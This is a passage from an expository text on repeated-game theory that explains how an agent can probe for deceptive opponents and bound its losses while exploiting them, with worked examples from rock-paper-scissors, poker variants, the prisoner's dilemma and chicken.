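But the agent has some control over *V*, since it decides how much it will eventually risk. If the stranger decides never to play for more than $20, and the hustler believes him, a single later game is worth only $20 to the hustler and a probe of $11 is enough. This limit also means the stranger can win no more than $20 a game from a real beginner.

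### What easy identification takes for granted

Under the right conditions, a player can quickly find out what sort of opponent it faces. Ahmadi and colleagues give a procedure for this, though in their case the prober is the deceiver, trying to identify its victim's learning rule. The deceiver starts with a list of candidate rules, each depending only on how often the deceiver has played each action in the last *m* rounds.

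If the rules involve no chance, the deceiver plays *m* actions to which at least two of the remaining candidate rules would respond differently. It eliminates every rule that doesn't match the victim's response, and repeats this until one rule is left. The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to *m* times the number of rules. With ten rules and a memory of five rounds (*m* = 5), about fifty rounds are enough.

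A victim that randomises is harder to identify, because no single response rules anything out. Ahmadi and colleagues treat each candidate rule as a slot machine. The deceiver pulls one by playing the sequence of 2*m* actions that would work best if the victim followed that rule. It counts only its payoff in the second half, since the first half serves to overwrite the victim's memory. A standard method for choosing among slot machines then steers the deceiver towards the sequences with the highest payoffs.

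The deceiver never has to decide which rule is correct, but it needs many rounds for its guarantee to be useful. It is guaranteed half the best possible payoff, minus an amount that grows with the square root of (number of rules) × *m* × (number of rounds). Ignoring constant factors, that amount is about 70 for ten rules and a memory of *m* = 5 in a 100-round game, where the most anyone could earn is 100. Over 10,000 rounds it is about 700, which is small compared with the possible total of 10,000.

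The procedure depends on three assumptions, and an agent that wants to expose a hustler can rely on none of them:

- *A known family.* The victim's rule must be on the list. A hustler can behave in ways the agent has never thought of.
- *Limited memory.* Old probes must stop affecting the victim after *m* rounds. A grim-trigger player remembers its first betrayal forever, and so may a person.
- *A reset.* Ahmadi and colleagues assume a "blank" action that gives both players nothing and, after *m* repetitions, returns the victim to its starting behaviour. A hustler does not forget what the stranger has shown him because they stop for a drink.

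Assuming that the opponent has limited memory is particularly useful. A later algorithm, from Chakraborty and Stone's *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, relies on this assumption. With high probability, it comes close to the best possible result against any opponent with bounded memory. It also has a safety guarantee.

Even a complete list of explanations can mislead the agent if it describes the deceiver too simply. A rule that counts past actions produces the same response to the same history, whatever the agent is trying to find out. A hustler's response also depends on what he hopes to win, so he may miss a shot at $5 that he would make at $500. If the list describes hustlers as people who always play to win, the agent will wrongly rule out hustling after that one miss.

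### Cheaper ways to find out

*Passive observation* means playing as usual and waiting. It puts no extra money at risk and gives the opponent no reason to think it is under suspicion. It can work well on simple opponents. *The Art of War* (2014) describes a strategy that identifies opponents from the history of play and adapts to them, and it can successfully invade populations using almost any known strategy that remembers only one round. But waiting will expose a grim trigger only by luck, such as when one of the agent's own moves is accidentally carried out as a defection. The agent should record the reply carefully, because it shows how the opponent responds to defection, which the agent would not have risked money to test.

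*Small-stake probes* work well for distinguishing between the innocent explanations. A beginner's bad habits show up as clearly in five-dollar games as in any others, and the agent can map them at little cost. Against a deceiver, small stakes are informative only when *V* is small too. The stake alone is also not a reliable measure of a probe's size, because a grim-trigger player punishes a trivial defection as heavily as a serious one.

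*Reversible probes* limit the damage to the time it takes the opponent to forgive or forget. In the earlier table, the same defection needs a 44% chance of success if the punishment is permanent, but only 4% if it lasts one round. However, the agent must know beforehand that the opponent forgives. If the agent thinks there is even a 10% chance that the opponent plays grim trigger, that possibility can account for most of the probe's expected loss.

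Some settings restart on their own. Chakraborty and Stone give the example of an auctioneer who sells repeatedly to a pool of bidders. Nobody can take back a bid, but the auction starts again with the next item, and the auctioneer keeps what it learned from the last one.

A *probe through a third party* spares the agent's own relationship with the opponent. The agent can watch how the opponent treats somebody else, or test one member of a group whose members all behave alike. Suppose the agent is playing the prisoner's dilemma above with ten such opponents at once and defects against one without the others finding out. The agent loses 16 if they follow a grim trigger. If they are unconditional cooperators, it gains 20 from the one it tested and, after seeing that player's reply in the second round, can defect against the other nine from the third round on, which gains 16.2 from each after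 discounting. The total gain is 165.8, so the break-even probability falls from 44% to 16/181.8, about 9%.

This depends on the opponents being alike and not sharing information. A deceiver can also treat people differently, and a hustler may play honestly against the stranger's penniless friend. If the deceiver knows that others are watching, *V* includes whatever it can win from all of them, so it has more reason to keep up the deception. That is how the chain store can afford a price war with a single rival. A third-party probe is therefore most useful when the deceiver thinks nobody else will find out how it responded.

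### What the opponent learns from the probe

A probe also shows the opponent that the agent has doubts, and often which explanations it is considering. The agent's next move reveals even more. If the stranger wins at $51 and immediately offers to play for $100, the hustler knows what it takes to convince him. With the next stranger who follows the same routine, the hustler might arrange two $100 games after the test. Keeping the disguise is then worth $200, so he deliberately loses the $51 game and finishes $149 ahead.

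An agent with a fixed testing routine is easy to identify by the procedure described above, since its routine may be one of a short list of obvious ones. A deceiver that knows when the tests will come also has an easier task, because it needs to act irrationally only at those times. If it can't tell a test from an ordinary move, it has to act irrationally all the time, and the resulting losses reduce what it gains from the deception. So it helps to vary the timing of probes and to choose ones that look like normal play.

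An opponent that is willing to cooperate cannot tell a test defection from the start of a betrayal, so it may retaliate or become more guarded. The agent can then mistake this reaction for the hostility it was testing for. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player that punishes defection for one round will respond to a test by defecting. If the agent takes this as proof of bad intent and defects in return, it will start a feud with an opponent that would have cooperated again two rounds after the test.

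An agent can also benefit when its opponent understands it. When two players both use the strategy in *The Art of War*, each identifies the other from its play, and they learn to cooperate.

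## Limiting losses in zero-sum games

The agent loses its stake when a probe exposes a hustler, and some deceivers will pass any test whose losses the agent can bear. In a zero-sum game, the agent can also choose strategies that limit how much even a perfect deceiver can win. Equilibrium play sets the strictest limit, but it gives up much of the profit available against an opponent who really is irrational. Several methods earn more than equilibrium play while still limiting losses.

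### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in 2011 that an agent could not try to exploit an opponent without risking the game value, but they later disproved this (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*). In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), Ganzfried and Sandholm pointed out that some of an opponent's moves lose money even to an equilibrium player. The agent can risk that money on trying to exploit the opponent and still have the game value if the attempt fails.

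A move of this kind is a *gift*. It gives an equilibrium player more than the game value in expectation, so it is not a best response to the agent's equilibrium strategy. The agent keeps a budget *k*, which starts at zero, and updates it after every round:

new *k* = old *k* + *u* − *v*

Here *v* is the game value and *u* is the expected payoff of the agent's strategy against the move the opponent actually made. Before each round, the agent considers only strategies whose exploitability is at most *k* and picks the one that does best against its opponent model. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this "risk what you've won in expectation".

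They illustrate gifts with a version of rock-paper-scissors that has a fourth, bad move. Suppose only the opponent can play it, and it loses half a point to everything. The game value is still zero. In the table below, the opponent seems to favour rock and then turns out to be a deceiver:

| Round | Budget before | Agent's chances of rock, paper, scissors | Opponent's move | Agent's expected payoff | Budget after |
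|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Bad move | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | Rock | +0.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1/3, 7/12, 1/12 | Scissors | −0.25 | 0 |

The agent cannot respond to the opponent's first two plays of rock because its budget for gambling is zero. The gift in round 3 lets it lean towards paper, and winning that gamble increases the budget, which allows a bigger one. The deceiver then wins back everything it gave away but no more, because the agent returns to equilibrium play when the budget reaches zero.

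The proof of safety relies on the budget, which always equals the agent's total expected payoff so far minus the game value times the number of rounds played. The budget can't fall below zero because the agent never risks more than the budget in a single round. The agent's total expected payoff is therefore at least the game value times the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does.

This also protects the agent against rising stakes, provided it measures its budget in money. After round 4 the agent can risk 1.25. If the opponent then proposes playing for ten times as much, playing paper with certainty could lose 10, which exceeds the budget. The agent has to play almost at equilibrium until it receives larger gifts.

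### Why lucky wins do not count

It isn't safe for the agent to gamble whatever it has actually won, though this might seem simpler. Suppose an agent in matching pennies tosses a fair coin in round 1. If it wins, it bets its winnings in round 2 by playing the same side again. If it loses, it tosses a fair coin again. An opponent that knows this rule can switch sides after losing round 1 and win round 2.

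Half the time, the agent wins 1 and then loses it. The other half, it loses 1 and then breaks even on average. Its expected result over the two rounds is −0.5, although it could have guaranteed zero, because it treated a lucky toss as a gift but made no matching allowance for unlucky ones.

Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, the budget would have stayed at zero, because a fair coin has an expected payoff of zero against either side of the opponent's coin. This means no move in matching pennies is a gift. Even an opponent who plays heads a thousand times in a row loses nothing on average to an agent that tosses a coin, though they would lose every round to an agent that plays heads. The agent therefore never gets a budget and can never exploit the opponent safely. The same is true of ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

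Gifts are easier to find in poker, where a player can fold the best possible hand. But a move may be a gift with one card and sensible with another, so the agent needs to know what the opponent was holding. Jeary and Turrini study versions of the method that assume the agent sees the opponent's card after every hand. The agent then assumes that the opponent would have played perfectly in every situation that did not come up. This can make the agent underestimate a gift, but it keeps the agent from risking more than the opponent has given it.

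### Tests in small poker games

Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their methods in Kuhn poker, a miniature game with three cards and a single bet. Against strong opponents that changed their strategy, all the safe methods did significantly better than an agent that best-responded to its model of the opponent. Jeary and Turrini ran similar tests in a six-card version, using the same four kinds of opponent. They repeated each 1,000-hand match 40,000 times. The agent always acted first, which is a disadvantage, so the game value was about −0.061 a hand.

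These were the average payoffs per hand for an agent that began with a nearly exact equilibrium strategy:

| Opponent | Always playing equilibrium | Risking what it has won in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.141 | 0.270 |
| Plays close to equilibrium | −0.038 | −0.036 |
| Plays at random for 100 hands, then best-responds | −0.041 | −0.035 |
| Plays equilibrium | −0.061 | −0.061 |

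The third opponent behaved like a hustler. It gave away money during its random phase and did not win all of it back in the other 900 hands, so the agent did slightly better than if it had never tried to exploit anyone. Safe exploitation gained the agent almost nothing against the near-equilibrium player.

Jeary and Turrini also tested a version that saves its gifts and exploits the opponent only towards the end of the match. Against the hustler it averaged −0.042, marginally worse than equilibrium play. The hustler had stopped making errors by the time this version was ready to exploit them.

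### Accepting a small total loss

The result for matching pennies depends on requiring the agent's expected loss to be exactly zero. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) find that an agent can profit from many weak opponents if it accepts a small total loss that does not grow with the length of the game. This holds even in rock-paper-scissors, where opponents never give gifts.

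Their agent mixes its equilibrium strategy with a learning algorithm that adapts to the opponent. The learner starts with a weight of about 1/445 in a 10,000-round game of rock-paper-scissors. When the agent estimates that equilibrium play is missing out on a large enough profit, it restarts the learner with double the weight.

The doubling is safe because the gains from each phase offset the risk in the next one. Suppose the payoffs are scaled so that the best and worst results in a round differ by 1. Compared with equilibrium play, the first phase can lose at most 1, and it ends early only if the agent is at least 1 ahead. The second phase can then lose at most 2, which would leave the agent 1 behind overall. If the second phase also succeeds, the agent is 3 ahead and can risk 4. Müller and colleagues track these gains and losses using estimated payoffs, and prove that the agent's expected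 total loss never exceeds 1.

The profits are less certain than the limit on losses. The guarantee of large winnings applies to opponents that don't react to the agent's moves, such as one that always plays rock. Even then, the agent may fall short of the best fixed strategy by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so it may need a long game to win much. The guarantee also requires an equilibrium that uses every action fairly often, because the agent sees only its own payoffs and learns little about actions it rarely takes. By contrast, Müller and colleagues point out that Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods don't guarantee any level of profit.

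A hustler gains little from deceiving this agent at constant stakes, since the hustler can win at most 1 more than it gives away. But the theorem assumes that payoffs are the same in every round, so an agent that agrees to raise the stakes a hundredfold could lose a hundred times as much.

### Preparing for a model that may be wrong

An agent also needs to decide which risks are worth taking. One way is to compute a *restricted Nash response*, an idea from 2007. The agent solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the agent's model of it with probability *p* and otherwise plays however it likes. The solution is an equilibrium strategy of the original game when *p* is 0 and a best response to the model when *p* is 1.

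Suppose the model in ordinary rock-paper-scissors is that the opponent always plays rock. Solving the modified game gives three different strategies, depending on *p*:

| Probability *p* of following the model | Agent's strategy | Gain if the opponent always plays rock | Greatest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each action equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
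| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

Below 1/3, the opponent can use its free moves to play paper and scissors often enough to hide its bias, so the agent has nothing to exploit. In the middle range, the agent stops playing scissors, which loses to rock, and keeps some rock to beat the scissors that a deceiver would play. This gives it two thirds of the possible gain for one third of the risk.

A simpler compromise is to play paper one third of the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. This also risks 0.33 a round, but it wins only 0.33 from an opponent who always plays rock. The restricted response wins twice as much for the same risk because the agent accounts for the deceiver when choosing its whole strategy.

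The agent can raise *p* until the possible loss becomes unacceptable, without having to believe that *p* is the true probability that the model is right. To do this, it needs to know the possible loss at each value of *p*.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

Li and Huang's July 2026 method, *confidence-scheduled restricted responses*, measures the possible loss directly. Their main test game is Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with six cards and two rounds of betting. A player can face 288 distinguishable situations in it. Li and Huang first compute a close approximation to equilibrium, and the agent starts by playing it. The method then has five steps:

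1. *Detection.* The agent sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups, such as holding a pair and facing a raise. For each of 30 combinations of group and action, it keeps a range of plausible frequencies that remains valid however often it looks. It flags an action only if the whole range is more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
2. *Conservative model.* The agent assumes the smallest error consistent with that range. Everywhere else, it assumes that the opponent plays equilibrium.
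3. *Candidate strategy.* The agent computes a restricted response to the model. It can set *p* to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.
4. *Exact worst-case check.* The agent searches the whole game for the best possible reply to the candidate. This shows the most that any opponent could win from it per hand, on average, beyond the game value.
5. *Deployment.* If that amount is within a budget set in advance, the agent plays the candidate without any changes. If not, it rejects the candidate and uses a lower *p*, returning to equilibrium play if necessary.

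For example, suppose an equilibrium player would raise 20% of the time in some group of situations, and the opponent has raised in 200 out of 400. Li and Huang's formula gives a plausible range of about 12 points either side of the observed 50%, from 38% to 62%. The lower end is more than ten points above the equilibrium rate, so the agent flags the action. It models the opponent as raising 38% of the time, which is 18 points above equilibrium, although the observed rate is 30 points above.

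In the main tests, a match lasted 800 hands and the budget was 0.15 chips a hand. The agent repeated the five steps after 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640 hands, and could move up at most two settings of *p* each time.

The first three steps can go wrong against a deceiver because they assume that past behaviour helps predict future behaviour. The fourth step doesn't use the opponent model. A false model may lead the agent to choose an unprofitable strategy, but that strategy cannot lose more than the budget on average, even to an opponent that knows the strategy.

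This guarantee is firmer than one that depends on the agent's model being roughly right. For instance, in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, Wang, Boularias and colleagues model an opponent with a set of strategies that very probably contains the real one, and their agent is safe with the same high probability. But a hustler who has behaved consistently for an hour can switch to a strategy outside that set at any time.

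#### Results against fixed opponents

Li and Huang tested their method on 24 opponents with fixed strategies. Twelve made one or two glaring errors, such as folding an unbeatable hand, and twelve had *diffuse* errors, meaning that they were slightly wrong in many situations. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play during the last fifth of each match, and the worst exploitability of any strategy the agent used:

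| Method | Gain, in chips a hand | Opponents exploited | Worst exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary gate | 0.034 | 11 | No limit |
| Simple mixture | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Confidence-scheduled restricted responses | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |

The *binary gate* plays equilibrium until it has proof that an exploit works, then switches to a full best response to its model of the opponent. To get that proof, it tries the exploit on a tenth of hands. It lost to three opponents because it kept losing money on these probes without ever collecting enough evidence to switch.

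The *simple mixture* plays a best response to the conservative model half the time and an equilibrium strategy the other half. It earned slightly more than Li and Huang's method, but one of its strategies could have lost more than 2 chips a hand to a deceiver, almost 14 times the budget. A best response can be extreme even when the model is close to equilibrium, because it always picks the action with the highest expected value, however small the advantage. When Li and Huang computed full best responses to several opponents, the most exploitable was the response to the opponent with the mildest errors.

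A restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 did nearly as well as the full method and happened to stay within the budget, so most of the safety in these tests came from using restricted responses rather than from adjusting *p*. However, choosing *p* in advance means guessing which values are safe. In a smaller test with six of the opponents, fixing *p* at 0.7 gave an exploitability of 0.248, well over the budget.

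The full method won less than a fifth of what an agent with perfect knowledge would have won. It found nothing to exploit in 11 of the 24 opponents.

#### Results against deceivers

Li and Huang also tried three opponents that change their behaviour. One shows a strong bias as bait, waits for the agent to act on it, and then plays the best response to the agent's current play. Against this opponent, the agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand over the match with the budget and 1.25 without it. Over 800 hands, those losses total about 7 chips and 1,000 chips.

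Another opponent knew the agent's strategy and best-responded to it on every hand. Its average winnings on any one hand were at most 0.063 chips, the limit the agent had calculated for the strategy it was playing. Without the budget, the agent lost an average of 1.79 chips a hand.

The remaining opponent played equilibrium for 400 hands and then began to make large errors. The agent was slow to detect the change because its counts included all the earlier hands. It missed some profit as a result, but it lost nothing by continuing to play equilibrium.

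Li and Huang ran the same three tests in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, and in a larger version of Leduc with five card ranks. They checked 36,000 hands altogether, and none had an expected loss above the calculated limit, allowing for a numerical error of 0.005 chips.

The budget limits the loss per hand, though, not the total. A deceiver who kept the agent at its limit of 0.15 chips per hand could take 120 chips over 800 hands, and more in a longer match. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule would prevent this, because the agent would stop gambling once it had used up its gifts. To limit its total loss, the agent could add up the calculated limit for each hand and return permanently to equilibrium once the sum reached a set amount.

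### What this safety costs

Li and Huang's agent waits for strong evidence, so it misses many of its opponent's real errors. It needs about 1,000 observations to distinguish a frequency of 28% from an equilibrium frequency of 10%, but in 800 hands it saw each group of situations only 40 to 155 times. Even with 155 observations, the plausible range around an observed 28% reaches down to 10%.

Longer matches help the agent exploit opponents with diffuse errors. In a version of the test designed for longer matches, it acted against only one of the 12 such opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Two of those seven exploits lost about 0.002 chips a hand but stayed within the budget.

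A large error can also go unnoticed if the opponent rarely has a chance to make it. In the five-rank game, Li and Huang tested three opponents that played perfectly except in one uncommon situation. An agent that knew about the error could have won at least 1.3 chips a hand, but their agent won nothing because the situation came up too rarely in 800 hands.

This slowness does help by making the agent expensive to bait. A hustler has to make large, frequent errors to get the agent's attention, and if those errors are gifts, it loses money on them even before the agent reacts. In Liar's Dice, Li and Huang had to use an opponent with an especially large bias as bait, since subtler ones would never have led the agent to act.

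The exact check is also limited to games small enough to search in full, because it has to consider every situation in the game. In Leduc it took about 3 milliseconds, while computing each restricted response took more than 6 seconds, so checking added almost no time. But Jeary and Turrini put the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at 10 to the power 161, which is far too many to search.

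### Safety in games too large to solve

Programs for large poker games usually compute an approximate strategy for the whole game in advance, called a *blueprint*. During play, they recalculate their strategy for the part of the game they have reached, which is called *subgame solving*. Hidden cards make this risky. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains that the right strategy in one part of the game can depend on what would have happened in parts the players never reached.

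Suppose the blueprint implies that an opponent who makes a large bet usually has a strong hand. The agent could recalculate its strategy on that assumption and fold almost every hand. An opponent that expects this can make large bets with weak hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm show in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* that solving the end of a game separately can produce highly exploitable strategies, even if the solution is exact.

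Brown and Sandholm avoid this by making sure the opponent can't gain from steering the game towards the recalculated part. They also use gifts, but within a single hand. If the opponent has passed up a better option to get to this part of the game, the agent can safely give back some of that advantage. It must divide each gift among all the parts of the game the opponent could have reached afterwards. If it counted the full gift in every part, it could give back more than it gained and become more exploitable than before.

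#### Safe Exploitation Search and its critics

Safe Exploitation Search (Liu et al., 2022) adapts subgame solving to exploit opponents. As it recalculates its strategy, the agent can choose any point between playing safely and best-responding to its opponent model. Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how exploitable the resulting strategy can be and a lower limit on how well it performs.

Later work questions how useful these limits are. A revised version of *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) points out that the 2022 method's bound relies on the estimated opponent being close to equilibrium. Opponents far from equilibrium are often the most profitable to exploit, and a hustler can easily pretend to be one. Ge and colleagues object that the method may not always be safe or increase the agent's profit.

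*Continual Depth-limited Responses* instead extends restricted Nash responses to larger games. The agent looks only a limited number of moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions beyond. If these estimates are accurate and the opponent follows the model, the agent earns at least the game value. It can still adjust *p* to trade profit against safety, but any error in the estimates weakens both guarantees.

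#### Measuring safety from the agent's own starting point

A guarantee based on the game value is difficult to use when nobody can compute an exact equilibrium. Ge and colleagues therefore propose *adaptation safety*, which requires only that exploiting an opponent doesn't make the agent more exploitable than it would otherwise be. The player in their rock-paper-scissors example meets this standard while gaining half a point a round. Their method, OX-Search, applies the standard during subgame solving. They prove that the guarantee holds even when the opponent model is inaccurate, and report better results than earlier methods in popular poker games.

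Jeary and Turrini had proposed a similar standard a year earlier. Their agent uses Ganzfried and Sandholm's budget, but replaces the game value with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent started with. Any strategy can then serve as a baseline, even a poor one.

But a deceiver can also win more from an agent with a poor baseline. In the six-card tests, one agent began with a strategy designed for three cards, which could lose up to 0.098 a hand. It won 0.481 a hand from the random opponent, compared with 0.270 for the agent that began with a nearly exact equilibrium strategy, probably because a lower baseline makes every hand add more to the budget, so the agent gambles sooner and for more. Against the hustler, however, it lost 0.047 a hand, while the agent with the better baseline lost 0.035. An agent can therefore meet a standard of safety relative to its baseline and still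 lose more than it would have with a better one.

#### Limiting the cost of probes

The same approach can limit how much an agent loses while gathering information. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), published a month after Li and Huang's paper, starts with a blueprint strategy whose worst-case payoff is known. It then limits the agent to strategies whose worst case is at most a fixed amount lower. This limit applies to probes as well as exploits, so the agent knows the largest expected loss a probe could cause before making it. "Censoring" in the title refers to hands that end without the players showing their cards, which hides some of what the agent wants to learn.

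The agent can describe the set of permitted strategies exactly with linear constraints. This makes it practical to search for a good strategy in a game of moderate size, but does not solve the problem for full-scale poker. Li and Huang describe extending their check to such large games as a central direction for future work. An approximate search may find one way to beat a strategy but miss a better one, and the agent would then underestimate its possible loss. It therefore needs an approximation that may overestimate the loss but never underestimate it.

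## Guarding against manipulation when interests partly coincide

In a zero-sum game, an agent that switches to equilibrium play gives up only the profit it hoped to make from the opponent's errors. In negotiation, trade and most other dealings, the players can also gain together, and an agent that makes the same switch may lose that shared gain. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, two cooperators score 3 each and two defectors score 1 each. An agent can guarantee itself at most 1 a round, by always defecting. This amount is its *security value*, and a strategy that guarantees it is a *maximin strategy*.

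In two-player zero-sum games, maximin strategies and equilibrium strategies are the same. Elsewhere they can differ, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, use these payoffs, with the agent's first:

| | Opponent yields | Opponent goes straight |
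|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Agent goes straight | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Yielding guarantees the agent 0.25, but players who take turns going first average 0.625 each. In one equilibrium, each player yields a third of the time. An agent that follows it against an opponent who always goes straight averages 0.08, less than yielding guarantees, so equilibrium play is no longer safe.

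An opponent may also hurt itself to hurt the agent. Suppose matching pennies had an extra move that let the opponent give both players −10. The agent's security value would fall to −10, because it could not prevent the loss. Always playing heads would then have the same worst case as tossing a fair coin. The budget rule for zero-sum games would count every ordinary round as a gift of about 10, and would soon let the agent play heads every time. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, point out this weakness in a similar zero-sum method and do not use that method in games with such a punishing move.

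### Regret and swap regret

One defence is to learn in a way that leaves a deceiver little to gain. An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout the game, with the opponent's moves held fixed. A *no-regret* learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

Fictitious play does not meet this standard. The opponent who alternated tails and heads beat it in all 100 rounds, although playing heads throughout would have broken even, so fictitious play's regret was 100. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every learner that never randomises can fail this badly. A rule called *exponential weights* avoids the problem by favouring the actions that would have earned most so far while sometimes playing the others. With two actions and payoffs between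 0 and 1, its expected regret is at most about 0.017 a round after 10,000 rounds.

*Swap regret* is a stricter measure. For each action, it measures how much more the agent would have earned by playing the best single replacement in every round where it played that action. It then adds up these amounts.

The two measures can differ greatly, as they do in a game adapted from Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. A strategist picks the row, a learner picks the column, and the strategist's payoff comes first:

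| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategist plays Top for 100 rounds and then Bottom for 100. The learner starts with Left and then plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. After 100 rounds the totals are 10 for Left, 0 for Right and −100 for Middle. The learner stays with Left for ten more rounds, until Left's total falls to zero, and then plays Right for the last 90. Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but the learner doesn't play it because its losses in the first 100 rounds keep its total below Right's.

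The learner finishes with 0, and no single action would have earned more, so its regret is 0. But the strategist played Bottom in all 90 rounds in which the learner played Right. Middle would have earned 90 in those rounds, so the learner's swap regret is 90.

The strategist earns 2 in each of the last 90 rounds, 180 in total. Its Stackelberg value is 0, because if it announced a strategy that favoured Bottom, the learner would choose Middle and the strategist would lose 2, and no other announcement earns it more than 0. The whole 180 is therefore a deception bonus.

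### What a strategist can win from a no-regret learner

Deng and colleagues prove that a strategist can secure nearly its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, if none of the learner's actions is redundant. The strategist plays the strategy it would have announced, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is clearly the learner's best. A no-regret learner cannot play any other reply very often.

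The strategist cannot beat its Stackelberg value by a lasting margin per round in a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same amount, or in any game where the learner has only two actions. If the learner has three or more, the strategist can beat that value in some games, including the example above, against exponential weights and other common learning rules that rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's.

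The constant-sum result is consistent with the earlier experiments with random games, in which deception brought the largest gains in zero-sum games, because the learner in those experiments never randomised and so was not a no-regret learner.

Deng and colleagues prove that a strategist cannot beat its Stackelberg value by a lasting margin against a learner with vanishing swap regret, however many actions there are. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, low swap regret means that the learner's action in each group was close to a best response to the strategist's average play in that group. The strategist therefore earned about as much as it could have by announcing that average play, and announcing a strategy earns at most the Stackelberg value.

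Hartline explains that once the learner in the example switches to Right, it starts a fresh record for the rounds in which it plays Right. Middle looks better in that record almost at once, whatever happened in the first 100 rounds. A standard way to build such a learner is to run a separate copy of a no-regret rule for each action.

Hartline's 2026 review also describes two limits. First, the protection can take a very long time to arrive. In one game, the strategist gains 1 whenever the learner makes a mistake that barely lowers its own payoff. If the reduction is 0.01, a learner whose average regret is still 0.005 can be making the mistake half the time, which gives the strategist an average of 0.5 a round even though its Stackelberg value is 0. The learner loses very little, so the delay matters mainly if the agent cares about what its opponent gains.

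The second limit is that Bayesian games, where players have private information, and games that unfold over several moves both require stronger conditions than low swap regret. Poker has both features, and in a pool hustle the private information is the hustler's skill. In a pricing game where the buyer's value for the purchase is private, a seller can extract that full value if the buyer uses a rule like exponential weights.

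Even where the theorem applies, it limits only what the strategist gains. In chicken, the strategist's Stackelberg value is 1, which it gets by always going straight. A no-swap-regret learner will learn to yield and accept 0.25, so an opponent can bully it without deceiving it. The learner also does badly in the prisoner's dilemma, because regret is measured with the opponent's moves held fixed. Defecting always scores better by that measure, so the learner will end up defecting nearly all the time, even against an opponent that would have rewarded cooperation.

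### Following others without rewarding bullies

DiGiovanni and Tewari designed an algorithm called LAFF, short for "Lead and Follow Fairly", to adapt to its opponent without making bullying profitable. It assumes that both players know all the payoffs and can use a public random signal, such as a coin toss, to take turns. It prepares for three classes of opponent:

- *Bounded memory*: the opponent follows a fixed rule that depends only on the last few rounds.
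- *Follower*: the opponent learns a best response once the agent's behaviour settles down. It may insist on a fair share or accept any deal the agent can enforce.
- *Adversarial*: the opponent may do anything.

LAFF's standard of fairness is the *egalitarian solution*, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values. In chicken, the players achieve this by taking turns, which gives them 0.625 each.

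LAFF works through three targets, starting with the most ambitious. For each one, it first tries to learn a best response that earns the target payoff, and if that fails it tries a second strategy. The first target is the most it could get by bullying the opponent, which is a payoff of 1 in chicken, and the second strategy is to bully. The next target is its egalitarian share, for which it proposes the egalitarian solution and enforces it. The last is its security value, for which it uses maximin play. LAFF moves on only when its average payoff falls further below the target than chance and learning time could explain.

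LAFF checks for exploitation in two ways. While learning a best response, it checks whether its own average payoff is clearly below a fairness threshold, which DiGiovanni and Tewari set at LAFF's egalitarian share in their experiments. While playing maximin, it checks whether the opponent's average payoff is about equal to the opponent's egalitarian share or higher. If either check detects exploitation, LAFF plays its half of the egalitarian solution. If the opponent does not play the other half, LAFF holds down the opponent's payoff for just enough rounds to make deviating unprofitable.

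In chicken, LAFF does not need these extra punishments. Suppose a bully always goes straight. An agent that always gives in gets 0.25 a round, and the bully gets 1. If LAFF instead takes turns, going straight half the time, it averages 0.125 and the bully averages 0.5. LAFF gives up half its payoff, but the bully would have done better by taking turns too.

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability and with some exclusions, LAFF's average payoff approaches a benchmark that depends on the opponent's class. For an opponent with bounded memory, the benchmark is the best response; for a follower, it is the best deal LAFF can enforce given what the follower will accept; and for an adversary, it is the security value. They also prove that an opponent with a fixed, bounded-memory rule that holds LAFF clearly below LAFF's fairness threshold will not average more than the opponent's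 own egalitarian share in a long game.

This second guarantee holds against a stubborn bully but not against a hustler who changes plan halfway through. It also requires an egalitarian solution that the agent can enforce, and in a short game the threshold must allow a wide margin for error.

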